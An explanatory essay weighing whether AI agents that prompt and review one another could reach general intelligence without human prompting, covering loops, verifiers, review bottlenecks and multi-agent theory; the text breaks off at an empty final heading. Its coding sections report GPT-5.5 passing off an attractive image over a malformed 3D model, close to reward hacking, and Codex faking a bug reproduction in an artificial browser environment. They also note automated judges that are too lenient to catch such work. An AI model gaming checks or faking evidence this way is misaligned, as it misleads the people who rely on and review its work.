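# Could AI Agents That Prompt One Another Reach General Intelligence Without Human Prompting?

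## The argument and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs with tools and memory, so it can take many steps towards a goal. Until now, a person has usually typed a request, read the agent's result and typed the next request. Some engineers and researchers now argue that agents could prompt one another instead, repeatedly setting each other's tasks and checking each other's work. They argue that such a system would no longer be limited by human speed or knowledge, and could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do, including learning new work.

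Some of this already happens. According to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, and its agents now delegate hours of work to other agents. People at the company still choose most of the goals. The dispute is over whether the agents need people to do this, or whether people do it only because it is convenient for now.

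### Models, agents and loops

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a model run by software that feeds the results of its actions back to it, such as the error message from a program it ran, and lets it act again until some stopping condition is met. By this definition, a model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the standing instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules, and a person or an agent can edit it without changing the model's weights.

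A multi-agent system has two or more agents that exchange messages or share files while they work. Often one of them is an orchestrator, which divides the task, prompts the other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, describes the model coordinating hundreds of other agents and sometimes more than a thousand. The extra progress that results from running more agents at the same time is called returns to parallelism. It can be small even in a large system, for example when all the agents try the same idea.

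In a loop, the result of one agent run determines the next prompt, and no person types it. Suppose a person writes down a goal once, such as making a slow web page load in under a second. An agent edits the code. A timer and automatic tests then run on the edited page, and the harness saves the results to a file, for example a load time of 2.1 seconds and one failed test. A second agent reads the file and writes the next prompt, perhaps telling the first agent to fix the failed test before any more tuning. The first agent tries again, and this repeats until the page is fast enough or the money runs out.

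Most of the difficulty is in the checking step. The verifier is whatever decides whether an output is right, and it may be a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark score or another model. The timer in the example supplies an external signal, meaning information the agents did not produce themselves. If the second agent had only read the code and given its opinion, the agents would have had no external signal. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and they find that demonstrated self-improvement has been stronger where the verifier was stronger. They also cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models without outside feedback mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made a correct answer worse.

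Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" for any loop that runs without human review, which would include the web page example. From here on, the term has a stricter meaning, a loop that receives no external signal once it has started. The web page loop is open in this sense because the timer keeps supplying facts about the world.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the case for general intelligence without human prompting runs as follows.

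1. People are slow to prompt agents and to review what they produce.
2. People can pass on only what they know.
3. Agents can take over both the prompting and the reviewing.
4. The gains from one round feed into later rounds.
5. The gains extend to all cognitive work.

Premise 1 concerns speed. Human latency is the time a system spends waiting for a person to prompt, decide or review, and it matters more as the agents get faster. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The premise is hard to dispute, but it adds little to the argument, because removing the wait only delivers the same work sooner.

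Premise 2, about knowledge, is too strong as worded. A person can ask for something that nobody knows how to do, as long as there is some way to recognise success. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of about 52 times, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. People set the goal and wrote the checks, but the result went far beyond what they would have produced in a working day. Human knowledge does limit which goals people think to set and which checks they know how to build, and the argument needs only this narrower premise.

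Premise 3 bears on both speed and knowledge. Agents routinely write the next prompt, but reviewing is harder, and so is deciding what to work on, where Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and people. Research offers little direct evidence about fully replacing people, because in nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a person still audits the outcomes.

Premise 4 also involves speed and knowledge, since a later round might run faster, start from a better method, or both. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each better system helps build the next. The total gain could still be small, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Researchers try to quantify this possibility with growth models of AI research.

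Premise 5 concerns generality. Without it, the other premises could all be true of a system that excels only at programming. A system can test a program by running it and a proof by using a proof checker, but it has no comparable test for an advertisement or a negotiation. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on their own output improve at tasks with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and get worse at other tasks.

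A more modest argument doesn't require AI to replace people entirely. Anthropic points out that even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people who spent all their time choosing them would each steer far more work than before, and AI development would still accelerate. That seems right only if the decisions left to humans don't accumulate faster than people can make them. It also supports a weaker conclusion, that progress would speed up while humans remained involved.

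### What a loop can change

"Self-improvement" covers three different things, and whether premise 4 holds depends on which of them a loop changes.

The least lasting gain is a better answer to one task. An agent drafts a report, a critic finds a mistake, and the agent corrects it. The report is better, but the agent starts the next one unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe such gains as real and measurable, but say they disappear when the episode ends.

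A loop can also change the harness. An agent might save a note on how to run a company's tests, write itself a new tool, or rewrite the instructions it gives other agents. These changes carry over to later tasks and can accumulate indefinitely. Mistakes can accumulate too, and a faulty procedure in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it. An agent's advice to itself also does not always help. On SkillsBench, a benchmark for written procedures that agents load as they work, procedures written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models produced no measurable gain. Chen and colleagues call this the central fact of 2026 about such libraries and list several newer systems that try to close the gap.

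Changes to the weights carry over too. A loop might collect the attempts that passed the tests and train the model on them, so that the next version starts with a better chance of success. The improvement then no longer depends on the agent finding and reading a note. But a lasting change is not always an improvement. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin in which a model was trained repeatedly on programming tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was accurate throughout.

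A good answer can affect later tasks if someone saves it in the agent's memory or adds it to the training data, but then the loop has changed the harness or the weights. A system that only improves individual answers can run for a year without becoming more capable.

### General intelligence and the distance to it

Researchers disagree on whom a general system should match. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) chose the average person. They argued that AGI hinges on matching an ordinary human's robustness on questions that are simple for people but require reasoning, web browsing and the use of tools. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. By 2025 the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions. Hendrycks and co-workers set the bar higher, at the cognitive ability of a well-educated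 individual. Matching the whole range of human specialists is more demanding still, since no single person can design a building, animate a film and analyse a company's accounts. The working definition of AGI, roughly the full range of human cognitive work, is closest to this last standard.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures part of that range with 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them freelance jobs, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and the input files, and human graders compare its work with the professional's on a three-point scale. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject the work, a 2 means it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does, and a 3 means it is also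 better overall. The headline score is the share of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. The graders agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent met the professional standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic listed 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting, about twice the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent therefore still falls short on nearly six projects in ten.

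Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent as critic. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved results, though it gives no separate figure for the critic's contribution. This is a small example of agents prompting and reviewing one another.

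The Center had less success replacing the human graders. It built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on older models, but the judge was far too lenient on two newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. This is close to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. The Center attributes the judge's errors to poor skill with professional software, and the gap may be smaller by now because models have improved at operating computers. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right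 order. A loop could therefore use such a judge to choose between two agents, but the judge would greatly overestimate how often either one finished the job.

A perfect score on the index would not show that an agent can handle projects that require dealing with other people, physical labour, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded them. The index also does not test whether an agent gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee does.

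### From Good to BabyAGI

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement is older than language models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015). Good started with a machine already above every human, whereas the argument about loops starts with agents that are still below that level. The first popular attempts to build such loops came in spring 2023, and Kahn (2023) described them within weeks in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer, released Auto-GPT, which split a user's goal into smaller tasks and prompted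 GPT-4 to carry them out. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, had wanted GPT-4 to run a company by itself and ended up with BabyAGI, a short script that took a task from a list, asked the model to do it, stored the result and asked the model for new tasks. Enthusiasts used such programs to look for sales leads and to write and debug software. But every step cost money, and Nakajima's first version could not act on its own answers or test a result before building on it. The underlying model was also too weak. On the GAIA questions, *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports an average of 5% for AutoGPT and 4% for GPT-4 with no loop. GPT-4 scored 14.6% when a person picked the right plug-in tools for each question, a far larger gain than the loop gave.

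Later systems have much stronger models and often better verifiers, which makes their results harder to interpret. To compare systems, it helps to ask what improved (the answer to one task, the harness or the weights), what served as the verifier, and what humans still supplied. BabyAGI at best improved its answer to the current goal. It had no verifier beyond the model's own output, and its users supplied the goal and paid the bill.

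## Coding loops in which agents write the prompts

Three years after BabyAGI, some people who build coding agents said they normally work with a similar loop. On 2 June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told the podcast Acquired that he no longer prompts Claude directly, according to WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026). Instead, he has loops that prompt it and determine what to do next. "My job is to write loops," he said. Five days later, according to the newsletter rentierdigital, Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent OpenClaw, recommended this approach to developers on X: "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents."

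In Slashdot's *Forget Prompt Engineering* (2026), Steinberger gives the example of telling Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look after a set of software projects, wake up every five minutes and hand out work. Cherny works on a larger scale. *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he said on 8 June that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days the number reaches tens of thousands. Both men work for companies that charge by the token, a short unit of text that a model reads or writes, and sceptical Slashdot readers pointed out that loops use a lot of tokens.

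### One loop, step by step

*Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes a loop of this kind in enough detail to follow. Addy Osmani, a former director at Google Cloud, now works on Claude Code at Anthropic, though he calls himself sceptical and warns about the cost.

A timer starts the loop every morning. An agent reads yesterday's test failures, the open bug reports and the recent changes to the code, and writes its findings into a file. For each finding worth acting on, the loop makes a separate working copy of the code, so agents can't overwrite each other's edits. One agent drafts a fix in that copy. A second agent, with different instructions and sometimes a different model, reviews the draft against the existing tests and the project's written conventions. The loop then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project's shared code, and sends anything it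 couldn't handle to Osmani's inbox. The model retains nothing between runs, so the next morning's run depends on the file, which also records what the agents tried, what passed and what is still open.

A loop also needs a stopping condition. In a later version of the essay, Osmani adds a description of the /goal command, which both Claude Code and Codex offer. The user writes a condition, such as every test in a certain folder passing. In Claude Code, a separate small model checks after each turn whether the condition holds, and the agent continues until it does. Osmani says the checker should be separate because a model is too lenient with its own work.

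However, the external signal comes from the tests rather than the small model, and an agent can produce convincing evidence without them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a video in which Codex appeared to reproduce a bug, with the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu tried the same steps by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. A second model that saw only the video could easily have approved it.

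Some loops never meet their stopping condition, so *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a spending limit, a check for lack of progress, and human approval before any irreversible action.

In Osmani's loop, a person still chooses the goal, writes the stopping condition and reviews the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The study covered only interactive sessions, so people's share is probably smaller in scheduled loops. At the finance company Ramp, automations already start more agent sessions than people do, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with two of its engineers.

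Cherny is also trying to let the agents choose the goals. Hundreds of Claude instances read user feedback and propose what to build next. In June he said most of their ideas were bad, but that he expected most to be good within months.

### Review as the ceiling

Starting another agent takes one sentence, but someone still has to check what it produces. Osmani (2026) argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that a team can therefore ship code only as fast as it can review it, and that extra agents lengthen the review queue. He puts the number of agents that most people can properly supervise in the low single digits. Some projects have gone far beyond that. Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, reports that a swarm of agents writing an emulator of Amazon's cloud services made 29,684 commits (saved changes) in three weeks. A reviewer working around the clock would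 have had about a minute to read each one.

Armin Ronacher, an experienced open-source developer, has tried working this way but had little success with code he cares about. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, complains that models react to each failure by adding a local defence. If a program crashes on a malformed record, the model adds code to tolerate malformed records, when the better fix is to make such records impossible to write. Each pass through a loop can add another defence, making the program harder to understand while it appears more robust. He thinks hands-off tools produced worse code in June 2026 than he got the previous autumn, when people intervened more often.

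This is one programmer's judgement. He also says loops work astonishingly well for translating a program into another programming language, speeding up code and searching for security flaws. Much of this work either produces results that can be compared with an existing program or produces code that nobody needs to maintain.

Enthusiasts reply that agents can do the reviewing as well. Cherny says in Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026) that Anthropic has several Claude agents with different perspectives review each other's code, and that they catch "pretty much every bug". *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is already redundant. Anthropic has published a lower figure. When it looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. That is impressive,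 because those bugs had already got past excellent engineers, but it is far from every bug. Catching bugs also doesn't address Ronacher's complaint, which is about code that works but that nobody can follow.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined how often projects on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, accept agents' code for configuring servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose involvement was undisclosed, compared with 78.9% of those from people. But when the study compared pull requests within the same project and accounted for their size, the agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's. The agents' higher overall rate seems to come largely from which projects they worked on.

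A merge is also weak evidence of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites one study that found most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review, and another that found merging is a poor indicator of the code's later quality. Reversals are a somewhat better guide. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), using data that ends in July 2025, found that projects later reversed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for people.

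The evaluation group METR (2026) tested the stopping condition more directly. It asked project maintainers to judge agents' solutions to real bug reports from their projects. All the solutions had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, so a loop told to stop when the tests pass would have stopped on every one, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so a current agent with a reviewer would probably do better.

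### How much time people cost

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. Let *h* be the share of the original time that goes on human steps, and let *s* be the speed-up of everything else. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a software change takes ten hours, two of which a person spends deciding what to do and reviewing the result. Agents that work ten times faster would cut the other eight hours to 48 minutes. The job would then take 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the person's two hours, so the job could never go more than five times faster.

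| Human share of the original time | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 0% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit from people |

The top row shows why people who already have fast agents are so keen to stop prompting them. Making the agents 100 times faster instead of 10 adds little to the overall speed-up, because the person then accounts for 96% of the remaining time. With agents that fast, cutting the human share to 5% more than triples the overall speed-up.

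The human share can also include time when nobody is working. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. If an agent had spent an hour on such a change, reducing that hour to zero would have cut the total time from starting work to first review by only 7%.

How much this delay matters depends on whether the tasks are independent. If they are, agents and developers can work on others while one waits. METR (2026) reported that developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they often did something unrelated while the agent ran. For such tasks, the delay matters little, though the reviewer's working hours still do. But if each change builds on the one before, every wait adds to the total time. Recursive self-improvement works this way, so the latency argument is strongest there.

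Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents, treating the part of a task that needs new human thinking as the share that can't be sped up. It notes that a team can use its agents to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing sooner. This makes output a poor measure of time saved. The research group Epoch AI makes the same point about the engineers who build Codex, who would have built less, or built differently, without AI.

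### When nobody is waiting for a person

Even with *h* at zero, the agents still have to wait for the tests. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code use at companies and found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Amdahl's law applies here too. If an agent needs 10 minutes to write a fix and the tests take 30, an infinitely fast agent would shorten the cycle from 40 minutes to 30. More computers can reduce the wait by running some tests in parallel, but they can't shorten a test that requires observing a program for an hour.

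Waits like these make running time a poor measure of autonomy, and most runs are short anyway. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish later reported a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Anthropic's data cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude loops that start a fresh agent on a schedule.

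Anthropic also found that when Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A loop without a person needs another agent to make that choice, or instructions that settle it in advance. These substitutes don't always work. One programmer on Slashdot wanted Claude to supervise overnight merges, each of which took one to four hours. In the morning Claude could correctly explain what had gone wrong and how to fix it, but it hadn't made the fix as instructed. He tried having one instance prompt another, and then giving instances opposing roles. Opposing roles worked best, but still not well enough to use.

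These loops can also be expensive. Steinberger's three-person team ran about 100 Codex agents for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens, which cost $1,305,088, or about $13,000 per agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. OpenAI paid the bill and treats the spending as research, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison estimated that his own moderately heavy use over 30 days, without agents running around the clock, would have cost $2,180 at the same kind of per-token pricing.

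A loop can cost less if it runs less often. In Jacobs's *Meet "loop engineering"*, Steinberger suggests waking the agent once an hour or once a day to save tokens. An hourly loop wakes it 24 times a day, compared with 288 times for his five-minute loop. But the cheaper loop is idle for most of the day, so a team that chooses it to save money still has to wait, now for the next scheduled run instead of for a person.

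### Speed and ability

The case that loops speed up coding is strong wherever a test can replace a person's judgement. Whether they make agents more capable is harder to assess, partly because a loop can succeed at tasks that a single run usually fails. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each independent attempt. Ten attempts then give an 89% chance that at least one works. The loop needs a reliable test to identify a successful attempt, and more attempts don't help if the agent's chance of success is zero. Agents also often repeat their mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

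These loops change only the harness, mainly the file of past work and the written instructions. Osmani says that with such instructions the loop "kind of compounds", because the agent doesn't have to work out the project again each time. The gain is real, but much of it is knowledge of one project, such as how to build the program or which past accident led to an odd rule.

Agents did become much more capable over the same period. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, as judged by another Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic also moved its staff to several new models in those months, and the tasks may have changed. To find out how much the loops contributed, researchers would have to keep the model and the tasks the same and change only how the agents work together.

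## The proposal that many limited agents add up to a general one

One proposal is that agents with different skills could make up for each other's weaknesses, making the group generally intelligent even if no member is. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They raise it as a warning because safety researchers mostly test and correct one system at a time, and could therefore miss a general intelligence that arose from many systems working together.

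### Patchwork AGI

The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then get an easy one wrong. If agents fail at different tasks, a group that sends each task to the right member should fail less often than any member would alone.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to look for trends in them. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can analyse the company's finances, although no single agent can.

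This example supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because B, C and D mainly contribute a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code. An engineer could give Agent A all three tools by editing its harness. A skill that is harder to transfer, such as one a model learned from data the other models weren't trained on, would be stronger evidence.

Cost is another reason to expect specialists. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper agents that are good enough and software that routes work between them. That would explain why a large network of agents might exist, but it doesn't show that the network could do more than the best model in it. So far, much of the progress towards generality has come from broader models. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose with successive general-purpose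 models, not with a collection of narrow ones.

To work together, agents need to find each other and exchange work. Shared protocols make this easier. For example, the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets them pass tasks to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards could matter as much as the agents' own skills. A patchwork AGI might develop gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might even develop without an orchestrator, if agents can borrow or buy skills from each other.

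*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how agents might divide into roles by themselves. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go ahead or give way, and they earn most when they choose differently. Each agent's past choices affect how others see it, so a slight tendency to go ahead can reinforce itself. Stable roles appear once this feedback passes a threshold, which depends on how long reputations last and how clearly agents can read them, among other things. In some versions, many roles appear at once and without warning. But the model only explains how agents divide into roles, not how they could get better at any task, and its payoffs favour different roles from the start.

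Tomašev and colleagues suggest detecting a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of cognitive work. This test is informative only if the best single member gets the same tools and budget as the group. Otherwise a group could pass just by having more tools or a larger budget, as in the financial report example.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that millions of narrow modules, such as one for retinal diseases and another for supply chains, would already amount to general intelligence, because most human expertise is narrow too. This is a lower bar than the working definition of AGI, which includes learning new work. A fixed collection would fall short of that definition, because someone would have to build a new module for any job the existing ones didn't cover. If an agent could build those modules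 for any job, most of the generality would lie in that agent.

The hypothesis doesn't remove people either. In the agent economy that Tomašev and colleagues describe, people mainly orchestrate and verify. Under the argument for general intelligence without human prompting, agents would do both jobs. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a version in which agents set the goals and hire people for narrow expert tasks or physical work, which they count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. That version would still need human labour, but not human prompting.

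### Groups of agents that are already general

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider what groups of agents could achieve once each member is as capable as a person. They describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. One of their four routes to it is group agency, in which many agents act as a single agent with its own goals, as a company does. A fully automated company would have some advantages over a human one. For example, its chief executive could talk to every employee, so it would need fewer layers of management.

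This route starts with general intelligence, the supposed endpoint of the patchwork hypothesis, so it offers little evidence that limited agents can become general. However, Genewein and colleagues explain where a group's extra ability might come from. Human organisations gain from parallel work and specialisation. In today's AI groups, the gains often come from parallel work, and specialisation is often superficial because the members may be the same general model with different instructions. It is an open question whether copies of one model can achieve more together than their separate efforts would suggest.

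Genewein and colleagues also describe how specialisation could compound. If specialising saves resources, the group can spend them on more agents, which can specialise further and save more. This would satisfy the premise that gains from one round feed into later ones. They say it is unclear whether the effect would be large or small.

### A society of thought

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always been social. On their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. Evans et al. expect the next leap in intelligence to come from large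 societies of people and agents, and see an early sign of this in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Their main evidence from AI concerns reasoning within a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained to reason before answering, with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models more often asked themselves questions, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views, even when the texts were similar in length. Kim and colleagues call this a society of thought.

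They then tested whether the conversational style helps. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing the feature the other way lowered it to 23.8%. Conversational features chosen at random helped much less, beating other random features by about 4 percentage points, so most of the gain seems specific to the feature they picked.

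The result suggests that a model can reason better by arguing with itself. It is much weaker evidence that grouping agents helps, because no separate agents took part. If one model can learn to hold the debate internally, the benefits of debate don't require a second model. In further experiments, models also learned to argue with themselves when training rewarded them for correct answers. That reward came from outside the models, and a group of agents would still need such a signal.

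### The formal case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove in *Position*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, that a system of specialists beats a single model. Their argument depends on how the amount of data a learner needs changes as a problem gets more complicated.

Suppose each input to a task consists of *D* numbers, or dimensions. Learning how the right answer depends on them requires examples from all over the space of possible inputs, which grows very quickly with *D*. But the inputs that occur may vary in far fewer ways. Twenty sensor readings from a robot arm, for example, might depend only on the angles of four joints. Liao and colleagues assume that the world's tasks have structure of this kind, and that each specialist can exploit it for its own task but a single model covering all the tasks cannot.

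Let *N* be the number of training samples, *K* the number of specialists, and *d* the number of dimensions in the most complicated specialist task. Each specialist gets *N*/*K* samples. Leaving out constants and routing mistakes, the errors are roughly

single model: *N*^(−1/*D*)

specialists: *K* × (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*)

The exponents matter most. Halving the error takes about a million times as much data for the single model when *D* is 20, but only 16 times as much for the specialists when *d* is 4.

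If *D* = 20, *d* = 4, *K* = 10 and all constants equal 1, then with a million samples the single model's error is about 0.50 and the specialists' is about 0.56. The specialists do worse because they split the data ten ways and the formula adds up their ten errors. With 100 million samples, the single model's error falls only to about 0.40, while the specialists' falls to 0.18. The specialists overtake the single model at about 1.8 million samples.

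The crossing point depends heavily on details that Liao and colleagues treat loosely. Adding up the specialists' errors overstates their overall error, because each input goes to only one specialist. If all ten tasks are equally common, the average error with a million samples is 0.056, and the specialists win easily. But the theorem that Liao and colleagues cite for noisy data has 2 + *D* where their formula has *D*. If we make that change for both sides and still add up the errors, the crossing point moves to about 4 billion samples. The formulas therefore support the claim that specialists eventually win under the stated assumptions, but not a prediction of when.

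### What the proof assumes

The proof requires someone to divide the world's work into separate tasks. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks overlap, and calculate that the specialists' advantage shrinks as the overlap grows but disappears only when the overlap is complete. Tasks can also depend on each other. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) compares two unrelated maths problems, one per agent, with a single problem in which one agent writes the reasoning and another gives the answer. Anchan and Sen (2026) summarise the theory in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*: training separate agents takes less data when the subtasks are independent, but dependent subtasks carry a penalty because errors spread from one agent to the next. The financial report's subtasks are dependent, since errors in Agent C's figures would distort Agent D's trends.

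The router, which decides which specialist gets each input, also has to be good, but not perfect. In the worked example with 100 million samples, the specialists lead by 0.22. If every misrouted task added 1 to the error, they would keep their lead until the router got 22% of tasks wrong. Routing becomes harder as specialists are added, but too few give too little specialisation, so Liao and colleagues say there is an ideal number of agents. In their formula, though, the specialists' own error also increases as agents are added, so the ideal number is one. More agents could be better if dividing the work more finely made each task simpler, but the formula doesn't include that effect.

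The assumption that a single model can't exploit hidden simplicity is the most doubtful. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) already listed several proofs that neural networks can. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Wenjing Liao (2024; not Junwei Liao, first author of the case for specialists) proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can too. In their result, how fast error falls depends on the smaller number *d*, and *D* only multiplies the error by a fixed amount. They also trained small language models on three datasets, and the measured exponents were within about 0.02 of the predictions.

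Having many tasks doesn't necessarily change this. Just as ten sheets of paper are still two-dimensional, ten tasks with four dimensions each don't add up to a problem with twenty dimensions. If the single model in the worked example could find the four dimensions, its error would be about 0.03 with a million samples and 0.01 with 100 million. It would beat the specialists at every amount of data, because it would learn at the same rate without having to divide its samples. This removes the exponential advantage that the case for specialists depends on, but it doesn't prove that a single model is always better, since the constants could be much worse for a network that has to keep ten tasks apart.

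Liao and colleagues make another argument, which they call the Average Trap. A single model has one set of weights, and if different tasks need different weights, the best compromise will be ideal for none of them. Such conflicts do occur in training, but the paper's calculation about data assumes a model large enough to fit all its training examples exactly, and that model doesn't need to compromise on those examples. Many large models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which the network sends each input to only some of its specialised parts. Liao and colleagues take the success of this design as support for their theory, but it equally shows that a single model can divide labour internally.

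The theory also extends from routing to networks in which agents pass work to one another. The total error depends on how much each agent amplifies the mistakes it receives. In a chain of ten agents that each double any incoming error, the first agent's mistake is 512 times as large by the end. If each agent halves incoming errors, the mistake shrinks to 1/512 of its original size, which is a good reason to include critics that can reduce the errors they receive.

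In these networks, work never returns to an agent that has already handled it. Engineers could represent a loop with a fixed number of rounds as a longer chain, but nothing in the theorem implies that the agents would be better in round ten than in round one. Their skill depends on *N*, the amount of training data, and exchanging messages doesn't increase *N*. The theorem describes division of labour at one moment and doesn't address improvement over time, which recursive self-improvement requires.

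### What agents lose by passing messages

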